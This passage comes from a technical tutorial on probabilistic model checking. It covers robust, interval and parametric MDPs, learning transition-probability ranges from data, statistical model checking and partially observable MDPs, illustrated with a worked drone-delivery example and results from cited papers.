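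When some of the objectives are LTL formulas, the checker also needs an automaton for each one, and the strategy may need memory to track its progress through the formulas and which objectives it has already met. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, extended certificates to these queries, and the certificates also cover the division of the model into end components. They also compute small parts of a model that are enough to establish the result, so that an engineer can see where it comes from.

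Kwiatkowska and colleagues reproduce a Pareto curve from a 2018 study of a mobile robot by Lahijanian and colleagues. The robot follows a fixed trajectory, and the strategy controls how it works out its position. Localisation uses energy, but a robot with a poor estimate of its position may hit something or miss its target. The curve therefore has three dimensions: the probability of avoiding a collision, the probability of reaching the target, and energy consumption. A designer with a limited battery can see from the curve how safe the robot can be with the available energy. The same computation produces the strategy for that point on the curve.

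## Transition probabilities that are not known exactly

All the results for the drone so far depend on the numbers in its table, such as the 0.05 probability of crashing between the midpoint and the goal. An engineer rarely knows such a number exactly. It may come from trial flights, a data sheet or a guess, and a model checker will compute an equally precise result even if the number is wrong.

A small error in a transition probability can cause a large error in the result over a long run. If a drone completes each flight with probability 0.99, it completes 100 flights in a row with probability 0.37. If the true figure for each flight is 0.98, the probability of completing all 100 falls to 0.13. The usual remedy is to give the model checker a range for each probability and compute results that hold for every value in the range.

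### Chance and ignorance

An engineer who knew that the crash probability was exactly 0.05 still couldn't predict whether the next flight would crash. This uncertainty comes from chance and is called aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, such as not knowing whether the probability is 0.02 or 0.08. More trial flights can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

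If crash probabilities of 0.02 and 0.08 seem equally likely, the engineer can use their average, 0.05, for a single flight but not for a series of flights. Whichever value is correct applies to every flight, so the probability that the drone survives 20 flights is the average of 0.98²⁰ and 0.92²⁰, which is 0.43. Using 0.05 for every flight would give 0.36, because it treats ignorance of the crash probability as if it were chance that varies independently from flight to flight.

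Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a range can represent real variation in a probability, not just ignorance of its value. If the crash probability changes with the weather, no amount of data will narrow the range to a single number.

### Interval and robust MDPs

In an interval MDP, each transition has a lower bound ℓ(s, a, s′) and an upper bound u(s, a, s′) on its probability instead of a single value. The set 𝒫(s, a) contains every probability distribution over next states within these bounds. In a robust MDP, 𝒫(s, a) can be any set of distributions, such as all those within a given total distance of an estimate. Robust MDPs can also have constraints that link the probabilities in different states.

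To plan for the worst case, we imagine an opponent called nature, who picks the distributions from these sets to make the controller's result as bad as possible. The robust value is the best result that the controller can guarantee against nature. A strategy that achieves it does at least as well in the real system, provided the true probabilities lie within the ranges. (The same idea works when several agents move at once, a case for which He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, add nature as an extra player.)

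For the maximum probability of reaching a target, the Bellman equation gains a minimum:

```
x(s) = max over a of  min over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of  Σ μ(s′) · x(s′)
```

Robust value iteration applies this equation repeatedly, as ordinary value iteration does. At each update, it has to find nature's best choice for every state and action. In an interval MDP, a simple greedy procedure does this. Suppose the drone's short route has these ranges, and the depot's current value is 0.75:

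| Next state | Current value | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| crash | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| depot | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| goal | 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

1. Sort the next states from the lowest value to the highest, as in the table.
2. Give each state its lower bound. These add up to 0.80, which leaves 0.20 to distribute.
3. Raise the worst state, the crash, to its upper bound of 0.20. This uses 0.15 and leaves 0.05.
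4. Move to the next state, the depot. It has room for another 0.10, but only 0.05 is left, so it ends at 0.10.
5. Leave the remaining states at their lower bounds. The goal stays at 0.70.

Nature thus picks 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70. If the drone always takes the short route, its worst-case probability of reaching the goal satisfies x = 0.7 + 0.1x, so x is about 0.778. Sorting the states in the opposite order gives the best case, where the probabilities are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 and the drone reaches the goal with probability about 0.947.

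Apart from this extra step, much of the theory of ordinary MDPs still applies. When nature chooses separately for each state and action, the controller still needs only a memoryless deterministic strategy to maximise a reachability probability. Policy iteration also works, and according to Suilen and colleagues it seems to be the preferred method for robust MDPs because it solves nature's problem fewer times, though they knew of no extensive experiments that confirmed this. Linear programming is harder to adapt, because the obvious way of adding nature to the linear program makes it nonconvex.

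### Ranges from data

Suppose the engineer makes 200 trial flights from the midpoint, of which 10 crash. The estimated crash probability is 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a range around such an estimate. With N observations and an allowed error rate of γ, the half-width of the range is

√( ln(2/γ) / (2N) ).

For N = 200 and γ = 0.05, this is about 0.096. The error rate γ means that if the engineer repeated the whole trial many times, the range would miss the true probability at most 5 per cent of the time.

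The probability of success from the midpoint could therefore be as low as 0.95 − 0.096 = 0.854. An aborted take-off only delays the drone, so this is also the worst case for the long route from the depot. If the other probabilities in the original table are exact, the short route succeeds with probability 8/9, or about 0.889. The robust strategy therefore takes the short route, although the long one has the higher estimated probability of success. It would take the long route only if the half-width were below 0.95 − 8/9, or about 0.061, which requires about 494 flights at the same crash rate.

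Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it allows for the largest spread a yes-or-no experiment can have, which occurs at a probability of 0.5. The Clopper–Pearson interval is designed for counts of successes and failures and is much narrower near 0 and 1. For 10 crashes in 200 flights, it gives a range of about 0.024 to 0.090. The long route then succeeds with probability at least 0.91 and remains the robust choice. The switch to the short route therefore resulted from using Hoeffding's inequality, and with the Clopper–Pearson interval the engineer would have needed almost 300 fewer flights.

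A larger model has many unknown probabilities, and the guarantee has to cover all of them together. The usual method divides the total error rate δ equally among the unknown transitions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every range then contains the true value, so the robust value is a valid lower bound for the real system. This is called a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The number of observations needed per transition grows slowly with the number of unknown transitions, because Hoeffding's formula depends on γ only through its logarithm. With 1,000 unknown transitions instead of one, each needs about 2.9 times as many observations for the same half-width.

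#### Ranges that include zero

For the 200 flights, the Hoeffding range for the probability of a crash is 0 to 0.146, after cutting off the negative part. But model checking tools usually require a lower bound above zero for every transition that can occur, because the graph searches that find states with probability 0 or 1 depend on which transitions are possible. If a range includes zero, nature can set the probability to zero, which removes the transition and changes the graph.

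For example, suppose each take-off attempt succeeds with a probability between 0 and 0.9. In the worst case, this probability is always 0 and the drone never leaves the depot. If the lower bound is 0.0001 instead, the drone eventually leaves with probability 1, whichever values in the range apply. A tiny change in the range therefore raises the worst-case probability of leaving from 0 to 1.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) note in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* that robust value iteration can handle ranges that include zero when the property is plain reachability. The difficulty arises with more general temporal logic properties. A common solution is to assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, and to replace each lower bound of 0 with a very small number. In the take-off example, the guarantee comes entirely from this assumption, so the engineer needs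 a good reason to believe that take-off is possible.

### Statistical model checking

An engineer with a simulator can also skip the ranges and estimate the final answer directly by statistical model checking. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of n simulated runs that meet the requirement is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 18,445 runs. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states, so a model with a billion states needs no more runs than the drone model, though each run may take longer.

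For a rare failure, ε has to be about as small as the probability of the failure. To check whether a drone crashes less than once in a million flights, ε must be about 10⁻⁶, and the formula gives 1.8 trillion runs. Other tests need far fewer runs. If the crash probability were one in a million or more, three million runs without a crash would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, so such a result would be good evidence that the drone is safe enough. But three million runs is still a lot, and the test may fail if even one of them crashes.

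Nondeterminism is harder to handle by simulation. Suppose an attacker can make the drone crash by choosing correctly between two actions 30 times in a row. Under the attacker's best strategy, the probability of a crash is 1, but if the simulator makes each choice by a coin toss, only about one run in a billion ends in a crash. The simulator could test many strategies separately, but there are about a billion sequences of choices here. When the outcomes also involve chance, the strategy with the highest estimated crash probability may have come out on top only because of random error in the estimates.

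Properties with no deadline are also hard to check by simulation, because a simulated run has to stop at some point. If the drone has been circling for an hour when the run stops, the run doesn't show whether it would eventually have landed. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) mentions methods that address this by assuming a known minimum for all non-zero transition probabilities. With that minimum, if a run has tried every available action in a loop often enough without leaving it, there is probably no way out. Methods that assume nothing about the model are typically limited to properties with a deadline.

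An engineer can account for the attacker's choices by using the simulator to learn an interval MDP. The attacker's 30 decisions, with two actions each, require only 60 sets of estimates, provided the simulator can start a run from any of the 30 states. The model checker then finds the worst sequence of choices in the learned model.

### Learning a strategy while collecting data

The data often comes from operating the system itself, so the current strategy determines which data is collected. For example, the robust strategy computed from Hoeffding ranges after 200 flights takes only the short route. A drone following it would never make the 294 further flights from the midpoint that could change the decision.

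Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this by computing two strategies, an optimistic one to collect data and a robust one to report as the result. The optimistic strategy assumes the best probabilities in the ranges. After 200 flights, the success probability from the midpoint could still be as high as 1, so this strategy takes the long route. They recompute both strategies whenever the number of observations of some action or transition has doubled. The engineer can stop at any time and use the latest robust strategy with its worst-case value.

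Besides Hoeffding ranges, they tested ranges that can follow a changing environment. Each range starts with a strength, which is the number of observations it counts for. Their experiments began with ranges from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and a strength of 5 to 10 observations. When new data agrees with the current range, the method uses the larger strength. After 10 crashes in 200 flights, the new bounds for the drone would be

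(10 × 0.0001 + 10) / 210 ≈ 0.048 and (10 × 0.9999 + 10) / 210 ≈ 0.095.

When the data conflicts with the range, the method uses the smaller strength, which gives the new data more weight. The new range may then lie partly or entirely outside the old one. Unlike Hoeffding's ranges, these have no guaranteed chance of containing the true probability, but Hoeffding's guarantee holds only if the environment stays the same.

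The updating ranges were the first to lead to an optimal strategy in every test environment. Strategies based on single estimates without ranges often did worse in the true model than the learned model predicted. With some exceptions, strategies based on ranges did at least as well as predicted. In one test, a player starts with 10 coins and can make six bets, each with a 0.2 chance of winning. The best strategy is not to bet. Only the single estimates led to a worse strategy, and they took almost 10,000 games to recover.

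In another experiment, the researchers swapped the probabilities of the available actions partway through learning. Of the three methods tested, only the updating ranges, with a limit on their strength, led to the best strategy both before and after the change. The researchers left out the Hoeffding ranges because their guarantee is meaningless when the environment changes.

### Shared causes

Robust value iteration assumes that the transition probabilities for each state-action pair can vary independently of those for other pairs. This assumption, called (s, a)-rectangularity, makes the computation easy, but it can allow combinations of probabilities that could never occur together.

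Suppose a drone flies east to deliver a parcel and then west to return home. A steady wind blows throughout, and a number w between 0 and 1 represents its unknown direction and strength. The outward flight succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.15w and the return flight with probability 0.95 − 0.15w, because a wind that helps in one direction hinders in the other. In an interval MDP, both flights have the range 0.8 to 0.95, so the worst case is a headwind both ways, with a success probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With the same wind on both flights, the worst case is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. An engineer who needs a success probability of at least 0.7 would wrongly reject the drone based on the interval MDP.

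The remedy is to assume that the wind is unknown but constant throughout the mission. The transition probabilities in different states then depend on each other, which makes finding the best robust strategy NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time.

An intermediate assumption, s-rectangularity, allows dependence between the actions within a state but keeps different states independent. Suppose the drone at the depot chooses between one route that succeeds with probability 0.7 + 0.2w and another that succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.2w, where w describes the wind. If nature observes the chosen route before setting w, it can reduce the success probability of either route to 0.7. If nature must set w first, the drone can choose a route by tossing a fair coin and succeed with probability 0.8 for every w. A robust strategy may therefore have to randomise,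 and the result depends on what nature can observe. Real wind does not depend on which route the drone takes, so the second version is more realistic here.

#### Can nature change its choice?

When the drone returns to a state and repeats an action, static nature must use the same probabilities as before, while time-varying nature may choose new ones. For reachability in an interval MDP, the two versions give the same value. The worst-case probabilities depend only on the values of the next states, which are the same at every visit, so choosing new probabilities cannot make the result worse for the drone.

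This is no longer true when the mission requires memory. Suppose the drone has two flights in which to inspect sensors A and B, and on each flight the wind carries it to A with probability p, between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise to B. If p is fixed, the drone inspects both sensors with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at least 0.48. If nature can change p between flights, it can reduce this probability to 0.4 by making the drone more likely to return to the same sensor, setting p to 0.6 after the drone inspects A and to 0.4 after it inspects B.

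A model checker that uses the standard automaton construction for temporal logic computes 0.4, even if the engineer believes p is fixed. The construction makes "at the depot, A inspected" and "at the depot, B inspected" separate states, and nature can choose a different p in each. The result is a valid lower bound, but it may be too pessimistic.

### Parametric models

A parametric MDP keeps the link between probabilities by writing them as expressions in one or more unknown parameters. Suppose gusts cause all of the drone's crashes, and the short route is twice as exposed as the last leg of the long one. If q is the unknown crash probability on that leg, the table becomes:

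| State | Action | Next state and its probability |
|---|---|---|
| depot | short | goal 0.9 − 2q, crash 2q, depot 0.1 |
| depot | long | midpoint 0.9, depot 0.1 |
| midpoint | continue | goal 1 − q, crash q |

Setting q = 0.05 gives the original probabilities. Solving the equations with q left as a symbol gives a success probability of 1 − 20q/9 for the short route and 1 − q for the long one. The long route is more likely to succeed for every q above zero, so the engineer can choose it without knowing q.

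In a parametric model, one choice of parameter values fixes all the probabilities before the run begins, whereas in a robust model, nature can choose them at each step in response to what has happened so far (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026, *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*).

Formulas like 1 − 20q/9 can become enormous in larger models. Even deciding whether any parameter values meet a reachability requirement is NP-hard and takes at most a polynomial amount of memory, according to *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025).

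#### Parameter lifting

Parameter lifting avoids the formulas by giving each state and action its own copy of the parameters, so that nature can choose their values independently, and then solving the resulting robust model. Because this allows combinations of values that the parametric model rules out, nature's worst case is a lower bound for the parametric model. If the bound is too low to prove the requirement, the method splits the range of parameter values into smaller pieces and repeats the analysis on each piece.

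In the wind example, a requirement might be that the round trip succeeds with probability at least 0.7 for every w between 0 and 1. Using separate copies of w for the two flights gives a lower bound of 0.64, which is too low to show that the requirement holds. Splitting the range in half gives a better bound. For w between 0 and 0.5, the outward flight succeeds with probability at least 0.8 and the return flight with probability at least 0.875, and their product is 0.7. By symmetry, the other half gives the same bound, so the requirement holds for every w. With four pieces the bound rises to 0.73, and with more it approaches the true minimum of 0.76. Computing upper bounds in the same way finds parameter values that violate a requirement.

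On each piece, nature's choices can be limited to the extreme values of the parameters if each transition probability changes linearly with each parameter. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. In their 2024 survey, Suilen and colleagues found Storm more advanced for parametric models and PRISM slightly more advanced for interval MDPs.

#### Sharing data between transitions

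If several transitions depend on the same parameter, data about one also helps to estimate the others. Suppose the engineer has data from 2,000 departures by the short route, with 200 crashes, as well as the 200 flights from the midpoint. Dividing the 5 per cent error rate between the two data sets gives a Hoeffding range of 0.067 to 0.133 for the crash probability on the short route, and 0 to 0.155 on the last leg of the long one. If the two crash probabilities are treated independently, the short route succeeds with probability at least 0.852 and the long one with probability at least 0.845, so the robust strategy takes the short route.

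But the crash probability on the short route is 2q, so q must be between 0.033 and 0.067. Without any new flights, the engineer can therefore conclude that the long route succeeds with probability at least 0.933, which makes it the robust choice by a wide margin.

Schnitzer and colleagues (2026) generalise this. They pool the data for transitions that have exactly the same expression, compute a range for each expression from the data, and find the set of parameter values consistent with all the ranges. They then compute the smallest and largest value of each expression over this set. The result is an interval MDP with narrower ranges, which robust value iteration can solve as usual. Nature still chooses independently in each state, but from a smaller set.

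They tested the method on a model of a Mars rover that communicates with its controller over unreliable satellite channels. The model has 191,868 states but only six unknown parameters. After 100,000 simulated missions, pooling alone placed the best strategy's probability of success between 0 and 0.797. The full method narrowed this to between 0.488 and 0.515, using the same data and the same 99.9 per cent confidence level. It took 115 seconds, compared with 92 for pooling alone. A tighter version of the method, which solves a linear program for every state and action at each update, did not finish within the two-hour limit.

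These results depend on the expressions being correct. If the short route were actually five times as exposed to gusts, the engineer's range for q would be wrong. The method can sometimes detect such mistakes, because they can leave no parameter values consistent with all the data. If the expressions are correct, the set of consistent values is empty with probability at most δ, so an empty set is evidence against the model.

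### Environments that vary from day to day

Wind varies from day to day, and a strategy that allows for the worst imaginable day may be too cautious to be useful. If days differ at random, an engineer can ask how often a strategy will fall below a promised level of performance. Schnitzer and colleagues (2024) answered this question for a drone that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, in a model with 4,096 states and 15 weather parameters. Their method requires neither the distribution of the weather nor the transition probabilities on any particular day.

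They sampled 600 environments, each standing for one day's weather, and used half of them to learn a single strategy. In each of the other 300, they simulated up to a million flights and learned an interval MDP from them. Solving this MDP gave a lower bound on the strategy's success probability in that environment. The smallest of the 300 bounds was 0.710, and the true minimum over the sampled environments was 0.711.

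If the strategy did worse than its minimum on more than 1.5 per cent of all days, the chance that 300 sampled days would include none of those days would be less than 0.985³⁰⁰, or about 1 per cent. This calculation assumes that the success probability on each sampled day is known exactly. Schnitzer and colleagues have only lower bounds, each with a small chance of being wrong, and allowing for a few errors raises the figure from about 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. They can therefore state with 99 per cent confidence that the drone's success probability will fall below 0.710 on at most 2.7 per cent of days. It fell below 0.710 in 0.3 per cent of 1,000 new environments.

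An engineer who can accept more bad days can ignore the worst few of the 300 results and promise a higher success probability on the remaining days. Ignoring five results raises the bound on the share of bad days to 5.2 per cent, and ignoring ten raises it to 7.5 per cent. The actual shares in the new environments were 2.3 and 5.7 per cent. These bounds apply only if future days come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so they do not cover a strategy certified on July weather and used in January.

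## Agents that cannot observe the full state

Every strategy so far has chosen its actions based on the exact current state, which real controllers often don't know. A robot's sensors may not tell it exactly where it is, and a participant in a security protocol cannot see the others' private data. If the best strategy for an MDP depends on hidden information, a real controller cannot follow it, and the maximum probability computed for the MDP may be higher than the controller can achieve.

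Hidden information matters just as much when an attacker makes the choices. Suppose an attacker has one attempt to guess a four-digit PIN. The PIN is part of the model's state, so one MDP strategy is to enter the correct PIN. The maximum success probability is therefore 1, although the attacker's real chance is 1 in 10,000. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with the code-breaking game Mastermind, which is trivial for a player who can see the code.

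### Observations and strategies

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP with a set of observations and a function obs that assigns an observation to each state. In state s, the controller observes only obs(s). States with the same observation must have the same available actions, since otherwise the controller could use the available actions to distinguish them. Strategies must be observation-based, meaning that they make the same choice after any two histories with the same sequence of observations and actions.

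This definition also covers noisy sensors, because the modeller can include the sensor's reading in the state. The function obs then keeps the reading and hides the quantity the sensor measures.

Memoryless deterministic strategies are enough to maximise a reachability probability in an MDP, but they may fail completely in a POMDP. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a robot on a small grid that has to reach a goal without entering a hazard. Two of the cells look identical to the robot. It needs to go east from one and south from the other, but a memoryless deterministic strategy must choose the same direction in both, so its probability of success is zero. A strategy with memory can go east twice and then south. A move east sometimes leaves the robot where it was, so trying twice makes the robot more likely to be in the right cell when it turns south. Choosing randomly between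 east and south at every step also gives the robot some chance of success.

Memory sometimes makes up entirely for missing information. Volk and colleagues hid the amount of fruit on each tree from the players of their orchard game, so the players can see only which kinds are left. They have only 546 different observations, but their maximum winning probability is unchanged because they can count the fruit as they pick it. In a variant, someone steals random fruit before the game begins. The players can no longer work out what is left by counting, and their maximum winning probability is 0.660, compared with 0.666 for players who can see how much fruit is on each tree.

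### Beliefs

Suppose the last leg of the drone's long route now passes through either an east gate or a west gate, instead of carrying a fixed 5 per cent risk of a crash. One gate is blocked, and it is equally likely to be either. The drone always gets through an open gate. It can also try to squeeze through a blocked one, which succeeds with probability 0.4 at the east gate and 0.6 at the west.

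A belief is a probability distribution over the states the agent may be in, given what it has observed. Here the belief can be described by a single number b, the probability that the east gate is the blocked one. Going east succeeds with probability 0.4b + (1 − b) = 1 − 0.6b, and going west succeeds with probability b + 0.6(1 − b) = 0.6 + 0.4b.

| Belief b that east is blocked | Success going east | Success going west |
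|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Without a sensor, b is 0.5 and the drone should go west, which succeeds with probability 0.8. If it can see the gates, it succeeds with probability 1.

Now give the drone a sensor that identifies the blocked gate correctly with probability 0.8. After each action and observation, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule. If it held belief b, took action a and observed z, its new belief is

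```
b′(s′) = Σ b(s) · δ(s, a)(s′) / P(z | b, a)   if obs(s′) = z
b′(s′) = 0                                    otherwise
```

where the sum runs over all states s, and P(z | b, a) is the total probability of observing z. If the sensor indicates that the east gate is blocked, the new belief is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

and the drone goes west, with success probability 0.92. If the sensor indicates the west gate, the belief is 0.2, and the drone goes east with success probability 0.88. Each reading is equally likely, so the drone succeeds with probability 0.90 overall.

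More generally, a drone that follows a sensor of accuracy q succeeds with probability (1 + q)/2. At q = 0.6 this is 0.8, no better than always going west. A sensor with an accuracy between 50 and 60 per cent does not help here, because the drone should go west whatever the sensor reads.

The sensor also affects the choice of route at the depot. The short route still succeeds with probability 8/9, or about 0.889, which is better than the long route without a sensor but slightly worse than the long route with the 80 per cent accurate sensor. The long route is better once the sensor's accuracy exceeds 7/9, or about 78 per cent.

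#### The belief MDP

The agent can always compute its own belief, so a POMDP can be turned into a belief MDP, whose states are beliefs. Taking action a in belief b leads to one new belief for each possible observation, with the probability of that observation. The maximum reachability probability in the belief MDP equals the maximum over all observation-based strategies of the POMDP. A strategy needs no memory beyond the current belief.

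The difficulty is that a belief MDP usually has infinitely many states. Suppose the drone can hover at the midpoint and take as many readings as it likes, with independent errors. If one gate has been indicated k more times than the other, the drone's belief that it is the blocked one is 4ᵏ/(4ᵏ + 1), which is different for every k. A drone that waits for a lead of k readings and then takes the other gate succeeds with probability

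1 − 1 / (2(4ᵏ + 1)).

This is 0.9 for a lead of one, 0.971 for two and 0.992 for three. The maximum probability is 1 in the sense that strategies can get arbitrarily close to it, but none reaches it, because the drone must either choose a gate while still uncertain or hover forever. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) shows the same effect in a POMDP with only three states.

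The assumption of independent errors matters here. If sun glare causes the wrong readings, measuring again from the same position may repeat the mistake.

### What no algorithm can do

No algorithm can compute the maximum reachability probability for every POMDP, or even approximate it. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this, and *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) starts from their result. The problem remains undecidable even if the probability is known to be either above 2/3 or below 1/3 and the algorithm only has to determine which. For an ordinary MDP, an algorithm can compute the exact probability in polynomial time.

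The result concerns algorithms that must work on every POMDP, so some POMDPs can still be solved individually, as we did for the gates. A program can also approach the answer from below by allowing more and more steps, as value iteration does. It could tell how close it was if it also had upper bounds that always converged to the answer, but no algorithm can provide such bounds for every POMDP.

Several related questions do have algorithms:

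- Whether some strategy reaches the target with probability exactly 1 is decidable. For the hovering drone, the answer is no.
- With a fixed deadline, only finitely many beliefs can occur. Deciding whether a strategy can achieve a given total reward by the deadline is PSPACE-complete, so it needs at most a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time.
- The maximum probability of avoiding a set of bad states forever can be approximated as closely as desired.

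The last of these holds because the maximum probability of staying safe can be bounded from both sides. The maximum probability of staying safe for n steps is an upper bound that converges to it as n grows. For the lower bounds, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) proved in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that if any strategy stays safe with probability above some threshold, then so does a strategy with finite memory. A program can go through all the finite-memory strategies, and each one gives a lower bound. Whether the maximum exceeds a given threshold is still undecidable, because the bounds may keep closing in on the threshold without ever showing which side the maximum is on.

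Fijalkow and colleagues also found a class of POMDPs for which reachability can be approximated. In these models, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Any model whose only hidden part never changes belongs to this class, including the drone example if the blocked gate is fixed before the flight. Their result guarantees that the algorithm terminates, but not within a reasonable time.

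### Bounds from both sides

For general POMDPs, model checkers compute a lower and an upper bound and try to narrow the gap between them. *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (2015) bases approximate solutions on the belief MDP, which PRISM approximates using a finite grid of beliefs.

The upper bound holds because extra information never hurts the agent. Suppose the grid contains the beliefs 0, 0.5 and 1, and a sensor reading gives the drone the belief 0.2. Since 0.2 lies between 0 and 0.5, we replace it with a lottery that gives belief 0 with probability 0.6 and belief 0.5 with probability 0.4, so the average belief is still 0.2. A drone that learns the outcome of the lottery can do at least as well as one that doesn't. Its success probability is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, compared with the true value of 0.88.

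With this grid, the overall upper bound for the 80 per cent accurate sensor is 0.92. If the grid contains only 0 and 1, the lottery reveals the blocked gate and the bound is 1. Adding 0.25 and 0.75 lowers the bound to the true value of 0.90. A finer grid usually takes much more computation, because the number of grid points grows rapidly with the number of states that share an observation.

Any observation-based strategy gives a lower bound. Exploring part of the belief MDP exactly, and switching to a simple fixed strategy wherever the exploration stops, gives a tighter bound. Bork, Katoen and Quatmann also "clip" beliefs. They remove a little probability from some states so that the belief matches another in a finite set, and assume the worst for the part removed. Most of their lower bounds were less than 10 per cent off, and their implementation handled models with tens of thousands of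 states.

An abstraction-refinement loop starts with a coarse grid and little exploration, solves the resulting finite MDP, and refines the places where the approximation seems worst. Bork and colleagues added such a loop to Storm in 2020. In one benchmark, a vehicle has to cross a grid and refuel without seeing its exact position. With 208 states, the loop found the exact maximum probability of success, 0.67, in under a minute. The maximum would be 0.98 if the vehicle could observe the full state. With 470 states, the loop reduced the upper bound only to 0.58 before running out of memory, while the best lower bound was 0.45.

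Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, closed this gap to between 0.445 and 0.446 in 20 seconds. Their method searches in depth instead of exploring all nearby beliefs first. It favours actions with high upper bounds and observations that lead to beliefs where the two bounds are far apart, then updates the bounds along the path. These are some of their results:

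| Problem | States | Observations | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid, position hidden | 17 | 3 | 0.928 | 0.928 | under 1 s |
| 20 × 20 grid, position hidden | 401 | 3 | 0.782 | 0.783 | 33 s |
| drone avoiding a moving obstacle with short-range sight | 1,226 | 384 | 0.884 | 0.957 | 2 h |
| rover choosing between good and bad rocks | 6,553 | 1,645 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.8 s |
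| refuelling on a 20 × 20 grid | 6,834 | 174 | 0.328 | 0.999 | 23 min |

On the 17-state grid, PRISM narrowed the answer only to between 0.21 and 1. Storm found the lower bound of 0.928, but it explored ten million beliefs, compared with 194 for the new method. The problems in the last two rows have almost the same number of states, yet the rover problem was solved in seconds and the refuelling result is nearly useless as a guarantee. Ho and colleagues proved that their lower bound converges if some optimal strategy needs only finite memory. They have no such proof for the upper bound, which does not converge in some models.

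### Strategies with limited memory

Another approach is to limit the strategy's memory in advance. A finite-state controller represents a finite-memory strategy as a set of nodes, where the current node and observation determine the next action and the next node. For example, a drone that hovers until one of two possible sensor readings has occurred two more times than the other needs three nodes while it hovers, one for a tie and one for each reading being ahead by one.

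Checking a controller is easy because the induced Markov chain needs only one state for each pair of POMDP state and controller node, and a model checker can solve the chain in polynomial time. The result is a guarantee for that controller in the model, even if nobody knows how much better another strategy could be.

Finding a good controller is much harder. With two actions and three observations, there are 8 deterministic controllers with one node, 4,096 with two and about ten million with three. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) presents a search with an outer stage that fixes a set of candidate controllers and an inner stage that explores it efficiently. The tool PAYNT implements this search.

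If the controller can randomise, its probabilities become unknown parameters. On the robot's grid, the robot must go east with the same probability p from both identical-looking cells, because it cannot tell them apart. With p left unknown, the model is a parametric Markov chain. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, proved that finding a randomised controller is equivalent to choosing parameter values for such a chain. Tools for parametric models can therefore search for the controller. The problem is decidable for a fixed amount of memory, but as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

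*Search and Explore* (2023) combines controller search with belief exploration so that each helps the other. Controllers provide good values at the beliefs where exploration stops, and the results of exploration guide the choice of a controller's actions. The combined method found controllers with values up to 40 per cent better than those from existing methods, and it used only a quarter of the memory that belief exploration needed.

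Chakraborty and colleagues learn a controller from examples. A sampling-based planner suggests actions for particular histories, a learning algorithm generalises them into a controller, and Storm checks it. If the check fails, Storm returns paths that violate the requirement, and the learner uses them to correct the controller. Their experiments, with a limit of ten minutes, show how much the best method depends on the problem:

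- For a robot avoiding holes on a grid, PAYNT usually found a one-node controller in about 0.01 seconds. Storm explored millions of beliefs and found no strategy with a safety probability above zero.
- For a robot that must go right 50 times and then down, the learned controller had 53 nodes and took 139 seconds. PAYNT found none in time. Storm solved the problem in one second.
- In the hardest version of a card-guessing game, only Storm found a strategy.

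Limiting memory is reasonable for a controller that an engineer will build, but it is risky when modelling an attacker, because a real attacker may remember more than the model allows. The maximum over attackers with three memory nodes is only a lower bound on what a real attacker could achieve, and a safety argument needs an upper bound.

### Deadlines and discounting

Planning researchers usually avoid undecidability by setting a deadline or discounting future rewards. A deadline is often realistic. If the drone has time for only two sensor readings, its best success probability is 0.916. The second reading helps only if the first indicated that the west gate is blocked, because after a first reading that the east gate is blocked, the drone would go west whatever the second showed.

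Discounting gives later successes less weight, which distorts reachability probabilities. Ho and colleagues ran SARSOP, a well-known discounted planner, on the 20 × 20 grid, where the true maximum probability is about 0.782. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, SARSOP's lower and upper bounds were 0.028 and 0.049. With a factor of 0.99999, they were 0.781 and 0.782. On the 470-state refuelling problem, however, the bounds with that same factor were 0.218 and 0.987. If the event is a crash instead of a success, discounting makes the system look safer than it is.

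### Games with hidden information

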